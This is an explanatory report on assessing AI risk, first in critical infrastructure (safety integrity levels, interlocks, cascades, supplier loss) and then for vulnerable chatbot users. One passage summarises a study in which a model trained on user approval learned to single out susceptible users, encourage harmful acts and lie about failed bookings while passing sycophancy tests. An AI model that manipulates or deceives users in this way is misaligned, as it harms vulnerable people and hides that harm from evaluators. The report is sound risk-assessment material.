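A general-purpose model could do office work for a utility, advise plant operators, or control equipment directly. The examples below illustrate how much the stakes can vary within one sector. Some may not yet be in use.

| Sector | Office work | Advice | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Summarising maintenance reports | Suggesting which generators to run | Charging and discharging a battery farm |
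| Water | Answering customers' letters | Recommending pump settings | Changing pump speeds |
| Transport | Writing notices about delays | Suggesting how to reroute trains | Setting signals |
| Telecoms | Drafting fault reports | Suggesting the cause of a network fault | Reconfiguring routers |
| Health | Writing up a consultation | Suggesting a diagnosis | Changing the dose on a drug pump |
| Finance | Summarising a loan file | Recommending whether to lend | Sending payments |

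CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) outlines where industrial organisations use each kind of AI. The US cybersecurity agency published this guidance jointly with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies in North America, Europe and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance divides an industrial organisation into layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom, controllers and control-room screens in the middle, and ordinary business networks at the top. Large language models typically work in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the plant. AI closer to the equipment is usually a predictive model built for one job, such as spotting early signs that a generator is failing.

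That was the position in December 2025, but the division may be weakening. In September, Lee (2026) wrote in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that companies were moving AI from supporting roles into the control of physical processes, and that some were exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists uses ranging from control-system dashboards to real-time management of electrical load and, more recently, groups of agents that support decisions.

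Accounts of AI in critical infrastructure often use "AI" for both general-purpose and specialised models, so they don't show how many language models control equipment today. In banking, the OCC's framework covers generative and agentic AI in particular, and lists credit decisions, payments and fraud detection among the uses examiners may encounter.

A model that only gives advice can also end up in control without any change to the software. If an operator approves every recommendation within two seconds, the model effectively runs the pumps.

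### What official bodies and researchers recommend

The cyber agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and models can produce plausible but false information.

For other uses, the guidance advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. Operators should test an AI system away from the live plant, and send data out to it rather than give it a permanent connection into the plant's network. They should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They should also keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. The guidance is voluntary and leaves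 each operator to set that threshold.

NIST, the US standards agency, has started but not finished more specific guidance. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile that would adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators tell suppliers what they need, including predictable behaviour, safe failure and a gradual rather than sudden loss of function. NIST had apparently not published a draft of it by early December. In September, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with new material on water systems, but the announcement did not mention AI.

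The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Load-Bearing* on 3 December. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and point out that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to replace some staff, leaving fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong. They think operators and governments should build in resilience now, because changing course will become much more expensive once services depend on AI.

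An assessor should judge each function separately instead of giving a whole sector one rating. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failure at a bank, which might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with a failure at a utility, which might cut off power or water. That contrast is fair for those two failures, but a bank's payment system could do far more damage than the software that answers a water company's letters.

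### Working back from the worst loss

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on infrastructure resilience, is organised around functions that people's lives depend on. An assessor can use the same starting point for a single organisation. For the water utility described earlier, which supplies 80,000 people, a consequence-weighted assessment might go as follows:

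1. Identify the worst credible loss, such as unsafe water reaching every home. "Credible" rules out absurd chains of coincidence, but it should not rule out an event just because it has never happened.
2. Work back to the functions that could cause it. These include keeping up the pressure, adding chlorine and opening valves, but not sending bills. Then list every system and person able to affect those functions, including any AI system.
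3. Decide how often the loss can be tolerated. The utility and its regulator might settle on once in 10,000 years for unsafe water and once in 1,000 years for a burst main pipe.
4. Estimate how often a dangerous situation would arise, and work out how reliable the protection against it must be.

The last step uses a simple division:

highest tolerable chance that the protection fails = tolerable losses per year ÷ dangerous situations per year

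Suppose a dangerous pressure surge occurs once every two years. To limit burst mains to one in 1,000 years, the protection can fail at most once in 500 surges. If the surge could make the water unsafe, the stricter limit of one in 10,000 years would apply, and the protection could fail at most once in 5,000 surges.

The third step is a value judgement that engineering can't settle. A very strict limit costs money that the utility could spend on other safety work, but customers who bear the risk may reasonably want a stricter limit than the utility would choose. Writing down the limit at least lets the utility and its customers debate it before an accident.

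### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliable a safety function must be. The standard uses one measure of reliability for functions needed no more than once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Average chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
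|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 (10⁻¹ to 10⁻²) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 (10⁻² to 10⁻³) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 (10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Surge protection that is allowed to fail at most 1 time in 500 needs safety integrity level (SIL) 2, and if the limit is 1 time in 5,000, it needs SIL 3.

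Safety integrity levels (SILs) are hard to apply to a language model. A SIL describes a safety function, such as "stop the pump within two seconds if the pressure exceeds 8 bar", together with the sensor, logic and switch that carry it out. A general-purpose model has no such function until somebody gives it one, so it would make little sense for a supplier to advertise "a SIL 2 model".

The numbers also cover only part of what the standard requires. They apply to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out, which engineers can count. Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, so IEC 61508 requires a disciplined development process in which engineers write a precise specification and trace each part of the program back to it. Developers don't write a model's weights to such a specification. The standard's software tables mark the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended"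 from SIL 2 upwards.

Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure would support a claim of SIL 2 for a rarely needed function, and 3,000 would support SIL 3. Those totals are harder to reach than they look because the tests have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare and varied. A language model's answer can also change with the wording or by chance, whereas a simple pressure switch responds to one number. If the supplier updates the model, much of the earlier evidence may no longer apply. For a function in continuous use, even SIL 1 would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on one machine. Simulation could shorten the wait if it captured whatever goes wrong in the real plant.

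Other kinds of AI may be easier to certify. Sheh and Stanley mention systems that combine learning with known physics and have verifiable performance guarantees. For a language model, the practical approach is to keep it out of the safety function. Engineers claim no safety credit for the model and assign the required SIL to an interlock, an automatic device that blocks a dangerous action no matter who or what asked for it.

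### A utility that receives 200 recommendations a day

Suppose the water utility has a language model recommend pump changes instead of letting an agent make them directly. An operator approves or rejects each recommendation, and interlocks are meant to block any dangerous change the operator approves. As invented figures, say the model makes 200 recommendations a day, 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, operators miss 10% of the dangerous ones, and the interlocks fail 1 time in 100.

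| Stage | Calculation | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 200 × 365 | 73,000 |
| Dangerous recommendations | 73,000 × 1/1,000 | 73 |
| Dangerous recommendations that operators approve | 73 × 10% | 7.3 |
| Dangerous changes that get past the interlocks | 7.3 × 1/100 | 0.073 |

The utility can expect 0.073 dangerous events a year, or about one every 14 years. If the operators stop checking, all 73 dangerous recommendations reach the interlocks, and the figure rises to 0.73 a year, or about one every 16 months.

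Even with a model that is right 99.9% of the time and two further safeguards, dangerous changes would get through too often. If each one could burst a main, and the utility tolerates that only once in 1,000 years, they would be 73 times too frequent. Cutting the model's error rate to a tenth would still leave them about seven times too frequent. The utility could also ask for fewer recommendations, limit the model to a narrow range of settings, or install better interlocks. Not every dangerous change would cause the worst loss, so a fuller assessment would run the calculation separately for each kind of change.

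The model also means the interlocks have to act much more often. If operators used to make a dangerous mistake once every few years, an interlock chosen under the standard's once-a-year measure was suitable. With the model, it has to act more than seven times a year, or 73 times if nobody checks. Engineers would have to reassess it using the hourly measure, which they could easily overlook because the interlock itself hasn't changed.

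### When one fault defeats every safeguard

Multiplying the three rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but sometimes a single fault defeats all of them, which engineers call a common cause failure. For example, suppose a pressure sensor gets stuck on a high reading. The model recommends slowing the pump, the operator looks at the same reading and agrees, and the interlock, which relies on the same sensor, detects nothing wrong.

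If just 1 in 100 dangerous recommendations comes from a fault like this, that is 0.73 a year, and all of them get through. Independent safeguards stop all but about 0.07 of the other 72.27, for a total of 0.80 events a year. That is about 11 times the rate without the fault, and slightly higher than if every operator had stopped checking.

Duplicating a safeguard helps less than one might expect because some faults disable both copies. Two interlocks that each fail 1 time in 100 would both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If 5% of each interlock's failures also affect the other, both will fail about 1 time in 1,700. Engineers call that 5% the beta factor, and they try to reduce it by giving the interlocks different sensors, power supplies and manufacturers.

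An attacker can also make several safeguards fail at once. Someone who gets into the plant's network might falsify the readings that the model and the operators see and change the interlock's settings. An interlock with its own sensor and no network connection would still work. The cyber agencies suggest training operators to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what they can see and hear. A second language model would be a weaker check, since different models often make the same mistakes.

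### Operators who rarely see a mistake

The operators' 10% miss rate is probably the least stable number in the calculation. At 200 recommendations a day, a dangerous one arrives about every five days. The utility has six operators, so each receives one about once a month, among roughly 1,000 safe ones.

An automatic warning could help them concentrate, but warnings are hard to trust when dangers are rare. Suppose a checking program flags 95% of dangerous recommendations and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. It would raise about four false alarms a day and one true alarm every five days, so only about 1 alarm in 22 would be real. For this reason, the agencies tell operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real problems. They also warn that alarm errors can distract people and lead to further mistakes.

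Operators find it harder to stay attentive when the model is more accurate. If only 1 recommendation in 100,000 were dangerous, an operator would see one about every eight years and might stop checking. Even if nobody checked, the utility would have 0.0073 events a year in the calculation, a tenth of the original figure. The loss of attention alone is therefore not a good reason to prefer a less accurate model.

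The calculation leaves out what happens when the model is unavailable. Operators who have accepted its recommendations for five years may no longer know how to balance the pumps themselves, and they would need that skill most during an emergency. The agencies warn about this loss of skill and recommend that staff maintain their manual skills while using the AI. For example, the utility could have each operator run the pumps without the model for one shift a month. This would be somewhat less efficient, but it would show whether the utility could still operate without it.

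### How a failure spreads

The worst infrastructure accidents are often cascades, in which one failure causes others. A simple model shows why they are hard to predict. If each failure causes on average *r* further failures, and *r* is below 1, then

average total number of failures = 1 / (1 − r)

When *r* is 0.5, one initial failure leads to two in total. At 0.8 the total is five, and at 0.9 it is ten. At 1 or above, the failures can keep spreading until there are no more systems to affect. Real networks are much less uniform, but in them too, a small increase in how strongly systems affect one another can greatly increase the size of an accident.

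The cyber agencies list a greater risk of cascading failure among AI's possible effects, because AI can link actions more tightly. For example, if the pumps, the power supply and the chemical dosing each have an agent that reacts to the others within seconds, a wrong reading in one can affect all three before an operator has understood the first alarm.

AI may also be least reliable during a cascade. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that systems designed for uncertainty that can be described statistically struggle in crises that go beyond their training assumptions. They recommend bounded autonomy, in which people limit how much the AI can do on its own. For example, the pump agent could need approval to act when the flow leaves its normal range, and could be restricted to providing information during an emergency.

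Pendleton and colleagues point out that failures can also spread because infrastructure increasingly depends on AI, while AI depends on data centres, power, water and telecoms. If a grid operator plans to use a model to restore power after a blackout, the same blackout could shut down the data centre that runs the model. Blackout recovery plans should therefore work without the model.

### The outages of November 2026

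A series of failures in November 2026 made many people wonder whether AI was already disrupting infrastructure. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies also reported no evidence of either, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

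The most disruptive failure was in the FAA's network on 13 November. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and that flights did not resume for more than four hours. The network's contractor, L3Harris, blamed two types of router that could not work together. It said that moving one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse, until the network received more messages than it could handle. *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the head of the FAA blamed a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre-optic line. These explanations differ in emphasis, but both concern ordinary network equipment. The case is good evidence that a local fault can spread widely, but it does not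 suggest that AI caused the fault.

AI seems to have played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after this patching. The agency said that an internal network had gone offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts may be true, since maintenance often includes patching.

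Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, offers a more familiar explanation for the cluster as a whole: organisations have put off maintaining and replacing old technology for decades. This also matters for AI, because an operator that adds an agent to a neglected network takes on all the network's existing faults.

### Losing a supplier

Even if a model never makes a dangerous recommendation, its supplier can stop providing it. Lee asks what would happen if a fall in the AI market made an application or its data unavailable overnight. The supplier might also withdraw an old model, suffer an outage or lose its own cloud provider.

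If the model stopped working, a utility that used it only for writing letters would work more slowly for a while, but one that had cut its control-room staff because the model made most decisions could be in serious trouble. Other utilities with the same supplier would be in trouble at the same time, so they could not lend one another staff as they might after a local flood.

Buying from a second supplier helps if the first one fails, provided that the two don't depend on the same cloud service. The cyber agencies suggest that operators ask whether a product can run on their own premises without a constant internet connection, and insist on being able to turn off its AI features. Lee recommends that operators list everything that depends on AI and keep the ability to operate without it. A utility can test that ability by disconnecting the model for a day under supervision.

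Lee also worries that operators will be unable to work out what went wrong after an accident, because many plants already record too little and AI adds decisions that are harder to trace. In data from Lee's company, industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Organisations with good monitoring are probably better run in other ways, so monitoring may not explain the whole gap. Even so, comprehensive monitoring is a sensible condition for connecting an AI system to equipment.

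### The cost of waiting

People make dangerous mistakes too, so a fair assessment compares the utility with AI to the same utility without it. Suppose that without AI, operators cause 0.2 serious events a year, or one every five years, by misjudging a situation or failing to notice a failing pump. With the model's help, that falls to 0.05, but the model's own mistakes add 0.073, for a total of about 0.12.

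In that case the model prevents about 0.08 serious events a year. If 1,000 similar utilities waited a year to adopt it, they would have almost 80 events that it could have prevented. But if operators stopped checking, each utility would have 0.78 events a year, almost four times as many as without AI. The same model could make a utility safer or much more dangerous, depending on how well the checks work. The utility can find out which only by measuring its existing accident rate and how often its operators catch planted errors.

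Some beneficial uses of AI carry little risk. A predictive model that reads sensor data but cannot send commands could warn of a failing generator weeks in advance. Its main danger is that staff rely on it and stop inspecting the generator themselves. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* lists better tools for detecting and responding to cyberattacks among AI's possible benefits, alongside the new threats it creates.

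Delay may do the most harm in cyberdefence, since attackers won't wait for utilities to finish their assessments. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition based on discussions with nearly 70 participants, argues that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. It calls on the US government to support AI-enabled defences in operational technology. Many companies would profit from such a policy, but a Google report cited by Grantham-Philips and colleagues gives independent reason to take the threat seriously. According to that report, attackers use AI to study security patches, work out which flaws they fix and exploit those flaws.

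This makes patching a choice between two risks. A rushed patch can take a system down, as seems to have happened at the NSA, while each day of delay gives attackers more time to use the flaw. The better choice depends on the consequences for each system. A utility might patch its public website within hours, since a failed update would only inconvenience customers. But it could disconnect its pump controllers from outside networks at once, test the patch on a spare, and then update one station at a time with an operator ready to take over by hand.

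## Assessing risk to vulnerable users

A chatbot can harm a small share of its users while most find it better than before. The companion app's record listed as its main unknown how many of its 50 million weekly users are vulnerable. The app's average safety score doesn't measure this number, and it can improve while vulnerable users become worse off.

Suppose a company updates a model, and 1% of its users are vulnerable. The old version gave harmful answers in 2% of conversations with vulnerable users and 1% of conversations with everyone else. The new version gives harmful answers in 10% of conversations with vulnerable users and 0.5% of conversations with everyone else. If both groups use the model equally often, these invented rates have the following effect on a million conversations.

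| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to most users (990,000 conversations) | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| Harmful answers to vulnerable users (10,000 conversations) | 200 | 1,000 |
| All harmful answers | 10,100 | 5,950 |
| Average rate | 1.01% | 0.60% |

The update lowers the average rate of harmful answers by 41%, but vulnerable users get five times as many as before. If a harmful answer is more than about six times as damaging to a vulnerable user as to anyone else, the update increases the total harm. The company would notice this only if it measured the two groups separately.

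### Person, moment and product

In a risk assessment, it makes more sense to treat vulnerability as depending on the person, the moment and the product than as a fixed trait of some people. Someone with bipolar disorder might use a coding assistant safely for years, then be in danger during two weeks of mania if a chatbot praises her plan to spend her savings. Age, mental illness, isolation and dependence on the advice all matter. A wrong answer is more dangerous for a person who can't afford a doctor than for one who will check it with a doctor tomorrow.

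A fixed label would restrict the woman with bipolar disorder for years and miss a previously healthy student at the start of a first psychotic episode. It would also miss differences between products. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found that technical work such as software development made up about 40% of use but carried very little risk of distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions. The risk was concentrated in less common kinds of conversation.

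Advice that is safe for most people can harm a vulnerable user, as when someone with an eating disorder is told how to eat less. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested how much this matters by having evaluators score the safety of chatbot answers with and without information about the user. Scores were lower when the evaluators knew the user's situation, especially for highly vulnerable users. Adding details to the prompts that users might realistically mention improved the answers slightly but did not close the gap between the two sets of scores.

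### Training that singled out susceptible users

A developer can also create a gap between groups by accident. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to earn a thumbs up from simulated users. Before this training, the model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings.

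In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave a thumbs up to sensible advice, but a few did so when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training reinforced this behaviour because it earned the most approval.

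Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same on these tests as it had before training. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a travel-booking setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, it talked users out of booking instead.

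The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Language models played the users. The backgrounds of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the effect also appeared without those hints. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters.

Later studies looked at commercial chatbots and real people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots on simulated users with different vulnerabilities. Risky behaviour was common and usually built up over several messages, as replies that seemed supportive individually combined to reinforce the user's problem. An audit of finished chatbots can't show whether training on user approval caused this behaviour.

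There is better evidence that immediate approval is a poor training target. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people rate chatbots after every conversation for a month. In the first session, people rated chatbots that tried to build a relationship 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than chatbots that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. A company that trained on first impressions would therefore make its chatbot warmer than users would want a month later.

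### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so OpenAI's percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
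|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. The numbers are also sensitive to small detection errors. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.03% of users for psychosis or mania, 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. Any cases the system missed would make the true number higher.

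The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis, and some may get help from a chatbot when they would not have sought it elsewhere. But the percentages can give other companies a rough idea of what to expect. If the companion app's users resembled ChatGPT's, about 75,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. The true number could well be higher, because people use the app for emotional support.

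ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure cited in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. At the 2025 rates, 700,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning. But the rates may have changed along with the users and the model.

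On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report, which it promised would provide more data. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but OpenAI has not said which figures it will include. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months over possible violence, but did not say how that number compared with earlier periods.

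*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, gives a more recent estimate, from December 2025. At the rates it measured, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving a severely vulnerable user and 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The study counts conversations rather than people, so its figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

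### Testing for the people at risk

An assessor should start by deliberately sampling the relevant groups. If 300 conversations with members of a group produce no failures, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that the group's failure rate is at most about 1%. If the group makes up 0.15% of users, a random sample would need about 200,000 users to include 300 of its members. It is much easier to recruit people with relevant experience, such as those who have recovered from a psychotic episode, or to use past conversations with the users' consent.

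Testers can simulate users when it would be unethical to expose real people to a risk. But simulated patients did better than real ones in the medical advice study, so a good result with simulated users is only weak evidence of safety. Evaluators should know each user's situation, and reports should give the results for each group separately.

The next step is to test long conversations, since a chatbot that responds well to one message may gradually stop doing so over 200. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds its test from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which a chatbot and its user reinforce each other's false beliefs. Eighteen people can't represent everyone at risk, but their transcripts show the slow build-up that a single-question test would miss. OpenAI also wrote a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models remained more than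 95% reliable in them.

Mental health clinicians should then grade a sample of the answers. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 responses from its new GPT-5 model and older models. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. Two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if both had chosen by coin toss. An assessor should therefore have several clinicians grade each answer and report how often they disagree.

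Automated grading is cheaper but may overstate improvement. In OpenAI's automated grading of difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the rate of undesirable answers fell from 73% with the previous GPT-5 to 8% with the new one, a reduction of about 89%. The clinicians found a 39% reduction on this topic. The two comparisons used different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grading was too lenient, but it is large enough to check.

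The assessor also needs to know what users would do without the product. A companion chatbot may be worse than a good friend but still better than spending the evening alone. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot and another played word games for three weeks, with no significant difference in loneliness or social health between them.

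People who already rely on AI may become less lonely when they stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or family for help that they would normally have sought from AI.

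Giving up AI had no significant effect on the participants' mood or wider well-being. They knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with it each day. A company that looked for vulnerable users only among the heaviest daily users could therefore miss some of those affected.

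### A month with a warmer chatbot

Trials that assign people to different versions of a chatbot can show which features cause harm. Kirk and colleagues had a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or politics.

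On average, the warm versions had no detectable effect on well-being. The difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, was also about the same. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A comparison with a separate group that used the chatbot only once suggested that the emotional conversations had failed to help rather than done harm.

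Some participants showed a less healthy pattern than the averages suggested. Over the month, 23% became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Among people who also discussed their emotions, the estimate was one more for every 11.

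This measure of dependency is not a clinical diagnosis. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and some of it may have been ordinary regret. The trial also studied the general population, so it can't show what happens to people who are already ill or isolated. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured emotional dependence and compulsive use separately from loneliness, and other trials should do the same, because one can worsen while another stays the same.

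Four weeks may be too short to see the most important effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and people may have turned to the chatbot because their lives were getting worse.

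### Age estimation, defaults and referral

Some safeguards require the company to work out who is vulnerable. OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, conversation topics and the user's stated age. If the estimate is under 18, the user gets ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings that OpenAI launched in August 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system keeps checking for new signals and that adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age through a verification company.

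Any such system makes two kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18. A hypothetical age estimator might perform as follows at two settings.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of teenagers it detects | 90% | 95% |
| Share of adults it mistakes for teenagers | 5% | 12% |
| Teenagers left in the adult version | 1 million | 500,000 |
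| Adults put in the teen version | 4.5 million | 10.8 million |

The strict setting protects another 500,000 teenagers but restricts another 6.3 million adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the teen version protects teenagers and how much trouble it causes adults. Outsiders can't judge this for ChatGPT without knowing its error rates, which OpenAI has not promised to include in its Community Safety Report.

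The Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the children's media charity Common Sense Media and takes some funding from AI companies, tested ChatGPT and found the first kind of error, treating a minor as an adult. It registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13. The tests show that the system can fail to act on a stated age, but they don't measure its overall error rate, because test accounts may not give off the same signals as real teenagers' accounts.

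Changing the default settings helps only if the new settings work. The Institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, more than 4,000 in total. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, which OpenAI's rules for under-18s are meant to discourage. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra applied these rules more consistently than its predecessor, but a model that improves in this way can still fall short of what a parent would expect.

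Other defaults can protect people without identifying them. OpenAI is limiting the detail ChatGPT gives users of every age about past mass attacks. A company could also make its chatbot less warm for everyone. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, while people found the colder versions more engaging over time. But among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

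When someone is in immediate danger, the most useful thing a chatbot can do is help them reach another person. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes plans to make emergency services easier to reach and let users add trusted contacts. In the Institute's tests after the teen launch, however, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. No alerts arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations, so a parent who relied on them might not learn of a sudden crisis.

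The right response depends on how certain the company is and how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a weak signal is enough. An alert to a parent needs stronger evidence, because it could expose a teenager to punishment or violence at home. A report to the police needs the strongest evidence and a trained person's review.

### Privacy, paternalism and benefits

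To detect distress or estimate age, a company has to analyse conversations that many users consider private. People who know this may avoid the subjects on which they most need help. The information can also reach police in other countries. Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian man accused of discussing plans to kill his young son, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only the man's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child's life, but a partial transcript is a poor basis for judging whether the man was a threat.

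Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether protecting teenagers must always reduce privacy. A company can improve the defaults for everyone without collecting new personal information, so it should try that first and collect data only for the risks that remain.

Safeguards can also be paternalistic. An adult with depression may want to discuss dark thoughts frankly without getting a helpline number after every message, and is entitled to make choices that a company considers unwise. The case for overriding a user's wishes is stronger for a child, or for someone whose illness temporarily affects their judgement. Even then, a short restriction that the person can appeal against is better than a permanent one.

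Restrictions can also take away real benefits. A third of participants in Kirk and colleagues' pre-trial survey had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Some chatbots designed for a specific problem have also done well in randomised trials. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting reduction in distress after one session, although the control group received no help. Students who used a well-being chatbot in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging, but both effects were very small. These results don't show that a general-purpose companion would help, but they are a good reason not to ban every chatbot that discusses feelings.

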